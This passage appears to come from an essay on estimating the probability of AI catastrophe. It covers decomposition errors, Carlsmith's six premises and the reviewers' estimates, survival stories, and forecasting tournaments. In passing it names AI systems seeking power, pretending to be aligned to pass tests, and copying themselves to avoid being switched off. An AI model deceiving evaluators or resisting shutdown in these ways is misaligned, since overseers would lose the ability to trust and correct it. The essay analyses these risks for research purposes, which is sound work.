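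Unpacking doesn't always have this effect. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that naming typical examples made no difference and that naming unusual ones lowered the estimates. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found conditions in which people's estimates for a full set of alternatives added up to less than 100%. When unpacking does raise an estimate, the higher figure may be more accurate. Appendicitis was among the three extra diagnoses, and a doctor who had forgotten about it would have needed the reminder. Similarly, listing the points at which an AI catastrophe might be averted could exaggerate the chance of averting it, or remind a pessimist of something she had overlooked.

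### When splitting a problem helps

Testing whether splitting improves accuracy requires questions with known answers. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people about ten quantities. Some guessed each quantity directly, and others estimated several parts that were then multiplied together.

Six of the quantities were in the millions or billions, and splitting the problem into parts improved the estimates for five of them. For the number of car accidents in the United States each year, direct guesses were typically wrong by a factor of 93, while estimates built from parts were off by a factor of 1.9. MacGregor and Armstrong report a typical gain of about 20-fold for these six quantities, but they calculated this by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median gain of about fourfold, which is still large.

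Splitting the problem into parts made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. Direct guesses about the number of Argentines who moved to the United States each year were typically wrong by a factor of 5, while estimates built from parts were typically wrong by a factor of 47. People disagreed about each part of that problem as much as about the answer, so the parts were no easier to judge.

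Splitting works best when the errors in different parts tend to cancel. If two parts are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. Errors also compound when a cautious reader estimates the probability of every step of an AI argument slightly too low. If she gives six steps 72% each when the right figure is 80%, she ends up with 14% instead of 26%.

The experiment was about quantities rather than probabilities, so it is only a rough guide to arguments about AI. It suggests that splitting a question is worthwhile when direct guesses are very unreliable and the parts are easier to judge than the whole. The first condition probably holds for AI catastrophe, but the second may hold for only some of the steps. Past trends are some help in judging whether companies will build systems more capable than people, but much less help in judging whether such systems, with harmful goals, would permanently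 take control. That step may be almost as hard to judge as the original question.

### Counting too many routes

Pessimists can make the mirror image of these mistakes by listing routes to a catastrophe. In a disjunctive case, any one of several routes is enough for the outcome, so that

P(at least one route) = 1 − P(none of them).

If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Adding the ten figures would give 100%, which is correct only if no two routes can happen together.

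The routes are seldom independent. Suppose all ten require AI systems to pursue goals of their own, and there is a 20% chance that they will. If they do, each route has a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe, independently of the others. Each route alone still has a 10% chance, but the probability of a catastrophe by any of them can't be higher than 20%, even if we add more routes that also require this.

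The claim that none of the routes happens is also a chain, so each probability in it has to be conditional on the earlier steps. In this example, if the first few routes don't happen, the systems probably don't have goals of their own, which makes the remaining routes much less likely. Avoiding extreme probabilities here raises the final estimate instead of lowering it. Twenty independent routes at 0.5% each give about a 10% chance that at least one happens. Someone who thinks 0.5% is overconfident and writes 5% instead will get 64%.

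This error can be hard to catch because people rarely do the calculation. It is easier to say that AI could go wrong in many ways and let the listener imagine a high total. But listing those ways may also correct the opposite mistake, since Bar-Hillel found that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, report that people very commonly judge "A or B" less likely than one of the two events alone, though it can't be.

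### Checking a chain

A reader of a six-step argument for an AI catastrophe can start by asking, for each step, whether the catastrophe could happen without it. If it could, she should either reword the step to cover the other routes or estimate their probability separately and add it to the product of the steps' probabilities.

She should then check that each probability takes the earlier steps as given. For the fourth step, it may help to imagine learning, some years from now, that the first three have happened, and to ask what else would probably be true. Companies might have ignored several warnings, which would make the fourth step more likely, or an accident might have frightened governments into acting, which would make it less likely.

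Finally, she should compare the product with a direct estimate, preferably one she wrote down before multiplying. Suppose her direct estimate is 60% and the product is 26%. MacGregor and Armstrong report that in earlier work, people with two conflicting estimates of a quantity tended to settle somewhere in between. Doing that wouldn't show her where the disagreement comes from. If the six steps were the only route to the conclusion, they would have to average about 92% each to give 60%. She can check which steps deserve a figure that high, and whether she was counting on some other route. If she finds neither, she should lower her direct estimate.

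## Carlsmith's six premises and the reply that survival is the chain

Joe Carlsmith's six-premise argument is a good case to try these checks on, because he gave a probability for every step and a dozen reviewers answered with their own. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers AI systems with three abilities: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what gaining or losing power over people would mean for those plans. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

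### Six premises

Each premise is about the years up to 2070, and each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. A "misaligned" system here is one that would seek power in ways its developers did not intend.

1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use: 40%.
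4. Some misaligned systems, once in use, seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Out of 1,000 futures, the first premise holds in 650, and each later premise reduces that number, to 520, 208, 135, 54 and finally 51. Carlsmith therefore put the probability of this kind of catastrophe at about 5%.

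Premise 3 comes closest to saying that alignment is hard. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it will meet, and he thought this might be much easier. They could train heavily against visible power-seeking, limit what the system can do, and test it before release. A system might pass the tests by pretending to be aligned, but he was unsure how common that would be.

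He was unsure of all these numbers. When he tried low and high figures for every premise, the result ranged from roughly 1% to 40%. He called 5% a lower bound because someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But the whole picture seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that most such pictures turn out to be wrong.

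By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Doubling premise 5 to 80% would alone be enough to do that. He had told one reviewer that he was thinking of raising that premise, because a world that has suffered $1 trillion of damage from such systems may be well on the way to something worse. A reader today might also treat premises 1 and 2 as nearly certain, since companies now spend heavily on AI systems that plan and act. Carlsmith's other four original figures would then give about 10%.

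### Twelve reviewers

The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with those of four reviewers: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who all write about the future of AI, and Thorstad, the critic of the power-seeking theorem.

| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. $1 trillion of damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Overall estimate |
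|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Aschenbrenner and Lifland differ by at most a factor of four on each premise, but Lifland's total is nearly 60 times as high because his figure is higher wherever they differ. Aschenbrenner gave the same figure as Carlsmith for the difficulty of alignment, but his total was a tenth of Carlsmith's. He expected APS systems to arrive later and thought failures would be relatively easy to correct. He also thought there was an even chance that permanent loss of human power would not be a catastrophe, since the systems' values might be only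 slightly wrong, or even better than ours.

Thorstad's total comes mainly from two very low figures, 0.1% for premise 3 and 0.5% for premise 5. Using Carlsmith's 40% for both premises would raise the total to about 0.7%. Someone who agreed with Thorstad but allowed a 1% chance that Carlsmith's total of 5% was the better estimate would have to raise their own estimate to 0.05%, more than 2,000 times Thorstad's total.

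Kokotajlo is the only one of the four whose overall estimate differs from the product of his six premise probabilities. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and his overall estimate of 65% implies that he either saw other routes to catastrophe or thought his probabilities for the premises were too low. Most of the other reviewers gave overall estimates close to their products, but this isn't evidence that the method works, because they may have got those estimates by multiplying.

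A writer on the forum LessWrong checked whether reviewers who gave one of the six premises a higher probability also tended to give the others a higher probability. They did in 13 of the 15 pairs of premises. If the pairs were independent and equally likely to go either way, this many would show that pattern only 0.4% of the time. But the writer told readers to put almost no trust in that figure. The pairs overlap, so they are not independent, and the writer wondered whether they would have included the result if it had pointed the other way. One reviewer had also given combined figures for several premises, which the writer split evenly among them, and this by itself makes high answers occur together.

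Even a reliable pattern of this kind would not show that any reviewer failed to condition on the earlier premises, because it compares reviewers with one another. A reviewer who thinks companies and governments handle danger badly will give several premises high probabilities, and may still condition each one correctly on those before it.

The pattern matters more to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. Suppose she thinks Lifland and Aschenbrenner are equally likely to be right. Averaging their totals gives her about 15%, but averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying gives her about 6%. The 6% is too low for the same reason Silver's figure for Trump was. Each premise that comes true is evidence that Lifland was right.

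### The superforecasters' answers

In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, people with top accuracy records in forecasting tournaments, to assess the same six premises. Their median answers were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and far lower for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Their overall estimate was 1%.

The superforecasters' first three medians multiply to about 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, so they appear to have been more worried than he was that companies would want to build these systems and would find them hard to align. Their last three medians multiply to 0.5%, compared with about 25% for Carlsmith. They were more optimistic than he was about whether misaligned systems would do great damage, and above all about whether the damage would spread until people had lost power for good, so it would be a mistake to cite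 their 1% as evidence that alignment is easy.

Part of the gap has little to do with forecasting. Premise 6 says that permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely an ethical question. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for this premise with his 95% more than doubles the product of their six estimates.

Their six medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave overall. The multiple-stage fallacy could explain this gap, but so could the use of medians, which can produce one even when everyone in a group multiplies correctly. Suppose Ann gives the two steps of an argument 20% and 80%, Ben gives them 80% and 20%, and Cara gives them 20% each. Their overall probabilities are 16%, 16% and 4%, so the median is 16%. But the median for each step is 20%, and these multiply to only 4%. If Cara had given both steps 80%, the step medians would have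 multiplied to 64%, while the median overall probability would have stayed at 16%.

A better test is to compare the product of a person's probabilities for the premises with the same person's direct estimate of the conclusion. Good Judgment's survey asked forecasters whether the two differed. Kokotajlo's product was 44% and his direct estimate was 65%, though he already suspected that multiplying gives answers that are too low.

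The superforecasters' answers also varied with the question. They gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most mental work, would exist by then. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to explain the gap. The superforecasters gave a 6% chance that AGI, if it arrived by 2070, would escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200.

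Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little. He did not find the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive. But he reasoned that higher figures from them would have made him more worried, so lower ones should make him at least somewhat less worried.

### What has to go right

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, thought that 5% was much too low. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* uses a shorter version of the argument, which Carlsmith wrote partly to reduce the bias from having many steps. This version has three premises: APS systems become feasible, aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy, and the misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares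 gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

Most of that gap comes from different views about AI and people. Soares thinks alignment will take longer than the time between one team building a dangerously capable system and someone using one, though he doesn't think it has to be harder than every other technical problem. He also doubts that a useful warning will come first, because few systems could do $1 trillion of damage without being able to kill everyone. And he doubts that people would act on a warning, since covid-19 did about $10 trillion of damage without ending research that makes viruses more dangerous.

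Carlsmith replied that he expected developers to have years of work with systems advanced enough for them to learn about the real problem. He also pointed out that the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island did much less damage than COVID-19 but still provoked a strong reaction.

Soares also suspected the multiple-stage fallacy. If people give each step about 50%, the product tends towards 1.6% for a six-step argument and 12.5% for a three-step one. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares also tested himself by quickly scoring all six original premises, and got 69% instead of 77%.

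Carlsmith's 5% is only weak evidence that he made this mistake. His probabilities for the six premises range from 40% to 95%, and his overall estimate in the three-premise version is well below the 12.5% that the drift would produce. But he deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so their agreement doesn't show that he avoided the mistake.

Carlsmith had also reworded the argument in positive terms, asking for the probability that each premise would be false, and estimated a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares objected that this changed only the wording. Survival still required just one premise to fail, so anyone who gave every premise a 50% chance would put the chance of survival at 7 in 8 on the short version of the argument. Soares wanted readers to consider instead a list of things that must *all* go right for humanity to survive.

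He offered an example. To survive until 2070, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be moderate could give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. (These were not Soares's own figures.)

Carlsmith replied that the argument then depends on whether survival really requires all three conditions. A mediocre research culture might solve the problem if it is easy, and less than 20 years might be enough. The residual probability matters here just as it does in an argument for catastrophe. If humanity had an even chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, its total chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to about 61%.

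Carlsmith thinks some claims do require many things to happen. His example is the claim that lightning will strike you on New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery. His own premises are also fairly plausible as requirements. AI systems can hardly take power from humanity unless somebody is able to build them, or take all of it without doing great damage. Soares's three conditions would certainly help, but they are less clearly necessary.

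A necessary premise can still be assigned too low a probability. If AI progress is very fast, for example, or institutions are incompetent, several of Carlsmith's premises may come true together. He agreed, and suggested making any such common cause a separate premise.

Lifland made a related objection by comparing the problem to a strategy board game, in which players aim for positions that are likely to win. With Carlsmith's premises, readers tend to picture a particular AI system and judge whether it would take over. Lifland wanted them to judge how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody releases such a system. If 20 developers each independently have a 95% chance of never releasing one, the chance that all 20 avoid it is about 36%. How much that matters depends on whether one release would be enough to cause a catastrophe or whether everyone else could contain it.

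Carlsmith thought the chance of reaching a good state depended on too many other things, including deliberate misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that these were outside the argument but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe. Lifland's 30% estimate is still exactly the product of his probabilities for the six premises, and it is higher than Carlsmith's because he gave four of the premises higher probabilities.

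### Four survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from the ways in which humanity might survive, but in their version any one of them is enough:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
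- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that does have the goal of destroying humanity.

Catastrophe requires all four survival stories to fail. Cappelen and colleagues estimate each story's chance of working on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed, so the risk is the product of the four chances of failure. If each story's chance of working is 50%, the risk is about 6%.

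Cappelen and colleagues raise a difficulty for each story. AI keeps improving and attracts a great deal of money and talent. A ban would need the whole world to agree, but every country would gain by continuing to develop AI. Powerful systems will probably have goals that conflict with ours, because resources are scarce and people plan to control these systems. Oversight has to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful, and people can make it only so reliable. They conclude that ruling out a significant risk would require unreasonable confidence in these stories.

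Whether that is right depends on how small a risk counts as insignificant. Each story would need about a 68% chance of working to bring the total down to 1%, and about 82% to bring it down to 0.1%. These figures aren't far-fetched for one story considered alone, but they are harder to defend for the later stories, which have to work after the others have failed. Oversight, for instance, would have to stop systems that are already extremely powerful and have destructive goals.

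Although they write about survival, Cappelen and colleagues still treat catastrophe as the chain, as Carlsmith does. The important difference is how they count futures that nobody thought of. Carlsmith's calculation counts any future that doesn't fit his premises as safe, while theirs counts any future that doesn't fit a survival story as a catastrophe. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes their approach as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then working out how humanity might be saved. That can be a useful way to organise the problem, but the assumption is not evidence that AI will do so.

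Another philosopher, Leonard Dung, argued that survival stories therefore give an upper bound on the risk, while a direct list of steps to catastrophe may give a lower bound. Dung also pointed out a missing story in which many superhuman AI systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the rest. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues agreed that their figure is an upper bound and were happy to add the fifth story, but they doubted that they had overestimated the risk by much. They compared their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might stay away, such as illness or a better party. The list is never complete, but if the friend stays away, it will usually be for one of the listed reasons.

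The comparison with missing a party makes the method look more reliable than it is. We know why people miss parties because we have seen it happen many times, but nobody has watched a society deal with AI more capable than itself. Readers also can't simply treat Carlsmith's figure as the lower bound and Cappelen and colleagues' figure as the upper one, because Carlsmith stops at 2070 while they consider a few thousand years.

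The next table gives the probability of catastrophe when a reader assigns the same probability to every item on a list. For Soares's conditions, it assumes that humanity survives if and only if all three hold.

| What the reader scores | What catastrophe requires | 30% for each item | 50% for each item | 80% for each item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | All six are true | 0.07% | 1.6% | 26% |
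| Carlsmith's three premises | All three are true | 2.7% | 12.5% | 51% |
| Four survival stories | All four fail | 24% | 6.3% | 0.16% |
| Soares's three conditions for survival | At least one fails | 97% | 87.5% | 49% |

A sceptic who gives 30% to anything that sounds speculative will conclude from Carlsmith's six premises that catastrophe is almost impossible, and from Soares's conditions that it is almost certain. She can catch the problem by scoring both lists and asking why they disagree.

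### Bentham's Bulldog and a five-stage estimate

A later dispute involved much the same arithmetic. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the probability of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He reached this figure by giving humanity five chances to escape, each assuming that the earlier ones had failed:

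1. Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents: 10%.
2. Ordinary training on human feedback prevents catastrophic misalignment: 70%.
3. Researchers solve alignment with more sophisticated methods: 70%.
4. The systems do something alarming before they are strong enough to win, and people shut them down: 60%.
5. The systems turn out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone: 20%.

The corresponding chances of failure are 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, which multiply to 2.6%. The Bulldog thought this meant a misaligned superintelligence was more likely than a car crash to kill his readers, and he urged them to consider working on alignment.

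He also expected someone to accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy, and answered in advance. He said that he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier ones had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply probabilities at all. He thought his case was unlike Silver's forecast about Trump because, even if AI systems are misaligned and nobody gets a warning, it is far from guaranteed that everyone dies.

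Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, made the accusation anyway. He accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful and that the Bulldog had avoided the most obvious errors, but argued that the Bulldog had not really imagined the earlier stages failing. The third stage assumes that ordinary training has failed, yet the Bulldog's reasons for optimism at that stage include using reinforcement learning to direct the systems' drives and training them in many different environments, which make up much of ordinary training.

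A reader pointed out to Harms that the Bulldog probably meant "human feedback" as shorthand for ordinary alignment methods. Harms conceded that much of his criticism of the second stage might then not apply. But the broader reading worsens the overlap with the third stage, because it leaves fewer methods that have not already failed.

Harms suggested merging the two alignment stages, which together give alignment a 91% chance of success. Merging them doesn't change the total, but it gives the Bulldog a single figure to check. If he had instead made a single estimate of 70% that some alignment method would work in time, his total would have been 8.6%.

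Harms thought 60% was wildly overconfident for the fourth stage. For it to happen, the systems have to do something frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. Harms countered with the Bulldog's own remark that five steps with an 80% chance each will all happen only about a third of the time.

This objection has the weakness that Harms finds in the Bulldog's estimate. People who have noticed a disaster and united against it are more likely to overcome it, so the later steps should get probabilities above 80%. A temporary ban might also be enough, if it gave researchers time to solve alignment. Harms knows that splitting survival into steps can exaggerate the risk. In an example from the same essay, someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels reasonable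 for a year she knows nothing about. Together, those estimates imply a 63% chance of catastrophe.

Harms also thought the stages left out some routes. People might use an aligned system to commit an atrocity, which the Bulldog had separately put at 8%, or they might gradually lose their influence to AI systems without any attack.

Harms would replace the five stages with two. The first is whether anyone builds superintelligence, and the second is whether things go well if they do. The Bulldog's total combines the chance that nobody builds it with the chance that it goes well. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend a ban, which would save humanity if it succeeded but wouldn't make superintelligence any safer. Harms thinks anyone who puts the risk below 5%, given that somebody builds superintelligence, is either overconfident or uninformed. On the Bulldog's figures, that risk is 2.9%, but it would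 be 7.2% if people had no chance of shutting the systems down.

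## What forecasting records show

Carlsmith's reviewers scored the same six premises, but their overall estimates differed by a factor of more than three million, so it would help to know whose estimates to trust. We can judge weather and election forecasters by comparing their past forecasts with what happened. Nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, but many of the people who estimate the risk have forecasting records on other questions.

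### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. But if it rains on about 30% of all days, she could achieve this just by knowing that rate and saying 30% every day.

A weather forecaster also gets a better Brier score for telling wet days from dry ones. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

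Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who says 30% every day scores

(3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21.

Another says 60% on five of the days, three of which turn out wet, and 0% on the other five, which all stay dry. She scores

(3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.12.

Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second is much more useful to anyone planning a picnic.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and superforecasters

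The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that on average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Their style of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than their politics did. "Foxes", who drew on many considerations and often qualified their views, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explained events with one big theory. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialities.

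This is good evidence for the habit that Karnofsky calls cluster thinking. But it doesn't justify dismissing people who worry about AI as hedgehogs with a theory about superintelligence, because a sceptic who answers every question by saying that the world usually changes slowly is relying on one big idea too.

From 2011 to 2015 Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers answered hundreds of questions about world events, mostly less than a year ahead. About an hour of training in probability improved their accuracy by roughly 10%, and people working in teams were 23% more accurate than those working alone. Each year the project called its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and grouped them into teams. About 70% of them stayed at that level the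 following year, far more than would be expected by chance.

The project did better still by combining forecasts. It gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the average closer to 0% or 100%. Pushing the average makes sense when people have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each independently learns a fact that raises her estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew both facts would be at about 84%. People who judge AI risk have mostly heard the same arguments, so there is much less reason to adjust their average this way.

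### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to run, held a tournament about threats to humanity. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology or existential risk in general. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the design in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and again in mixed teams. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts.

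The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward the winners, so they used "reciprocal scoring" for questions about dates after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and earned more for getting this right. The organisers gave prizes for good written explanations as well.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The next table lists other medians, most of which Karger gave in the interview. The experts in each row specialize in that subject, except in the row on natural causes.

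| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction by 2100 | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Asteroids or other non-human causes bring extinction by 2100 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year before 2100 | 2–3% | 25% |
| Year when advanced AI arrives | 2060 | 2046 |

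The experts were not more pessimistic than the superforecasters about everything, since the two groups agreed about the risks from asteroids and other natural causes, where there is a long record to go on. Their predicted dates for the arrival of advanced AI were also within 14 years of each other. They disagreed much more about its effects on the economy and on people.

Medians hide some unusual opinions. In *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, McCluskey recalls taking part as a superforecaster and raising his estimate of the risk from non-human causes to 2%, mainly because aliens might be watching us and get nervous about our ability to colonise other star systems. In a group of about 90, that one answer would raise the average by roughly 0.02 percentage points, several times the median for the whole question.

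Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they were looking for evidence that they were right, and felt freer to do so on questions where they could not be shown wrong for decades. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else would be.

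The first of these findings need not be a sign of bias, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses people has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the next two years. The second is better evidence of bias, because the organisers could compare those guesses with what other participants said.

The participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts, a measure called reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median extinction risk of 0.24%, although that was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may show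 only that they know one another's views.

### Complaints from the participants

McCluskey thought the organisers had spread people's attention too thinly across 59 questions, and that it might have been better to concentrate on a few important ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. McCluskey met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though each participant met only a small share of the others. Many superforecasters regarded recent AI progress as a repeat of earlier hype, and McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough to see why this time might be different.

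Other participants commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One had wanted to arrange calls because they found written comment threads unsuited to such complicated subjects. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another comment put the drop-out rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Superforecasters outnumbered AI experts by roughly three to one on the AI extinction question, and McCluskey suspected that this put mild pressure on the experts.

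These complaints make the lack of agreement less surprising, but we can't infer from them which side would have moved if the discussion had gone deeper. An expert who commented on McCluskey's account remembered persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates by mentioning things they had not considered, though the overall change was small. McCluskey saw superforecasters become more sceptical about AI risk as the discussion went on.

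The experts may also have been an unusual group. A commenter on the announcement, quoting the tournament report, wrote that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists have worried about AI for years, so experts from that movement are more likely than others to have chosen the subject because they were already worried.

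The way the organisers asked a question could also greatly affect the answers. When they asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on superforecasters and experts, but another commenter pointed out that a much smaller effect could still be enormous.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed

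In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive discussion, an "adversarial collaboration". *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which the institute summarised in a forum post, describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics worked together to find out why they disagreed. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The worried group consisted of experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the funder, and by others in the effective altruism community.

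Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion did not account for all of that fall, since half of the six worried people who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

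The organisers thought misunderstanding probably didn't explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The organisers expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 percentage points.

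We can see why from the sceptics' own estimates. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave this discovery about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. A current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates one might have later, weighted by their probability, so not making the discovery should lower the sceptics' estimate only to about 0.09%.

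The groups agreed on some surprising things. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics also saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a population collapse or widespread misery within a thousand years. They differed mainly on timing. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100. They must have expected most of the danger to come later, or to fall short of an existential catastrophe.

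The organisers traced the disagreement over 2100 to four questions:

- How long will it take AI to become far more capable than people at everything that matters?
- How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction?
- Will killing every human remain difficult even for a very advanced system?
- How well will society respond to the danger?

Only the second is directly about whether it is hard to give AI systems the right goals. Someone could expect alignment to fail regularly and still give extinction a very low probability, because they think a hostile AI system would struggle to reach people in remote places. Superforecasters made that argument in the 2022 tournament.

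The disagreements on these questions reflected more general differences in outlook. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world changes slowly, and the worried group from what happened to other animals after a more intelligent species, such as humans, arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

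### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports the results, which show that both superforecasters and experts did badly on AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%.

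Language models also scored higher than either group expected on three other tests. Superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.3% on MATH (competition problems), 7.2% on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and 20.1% on QuALITY (understanding of long texts). Experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Averaged over all four tests, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

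Each of the four results favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of between about 2 and 4. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65, but that would be correct only if the results were independent. All four depended on how quickly AI models improved between 2022 and 2025, so the combined ratio should be much nearer to 4 than to 65.

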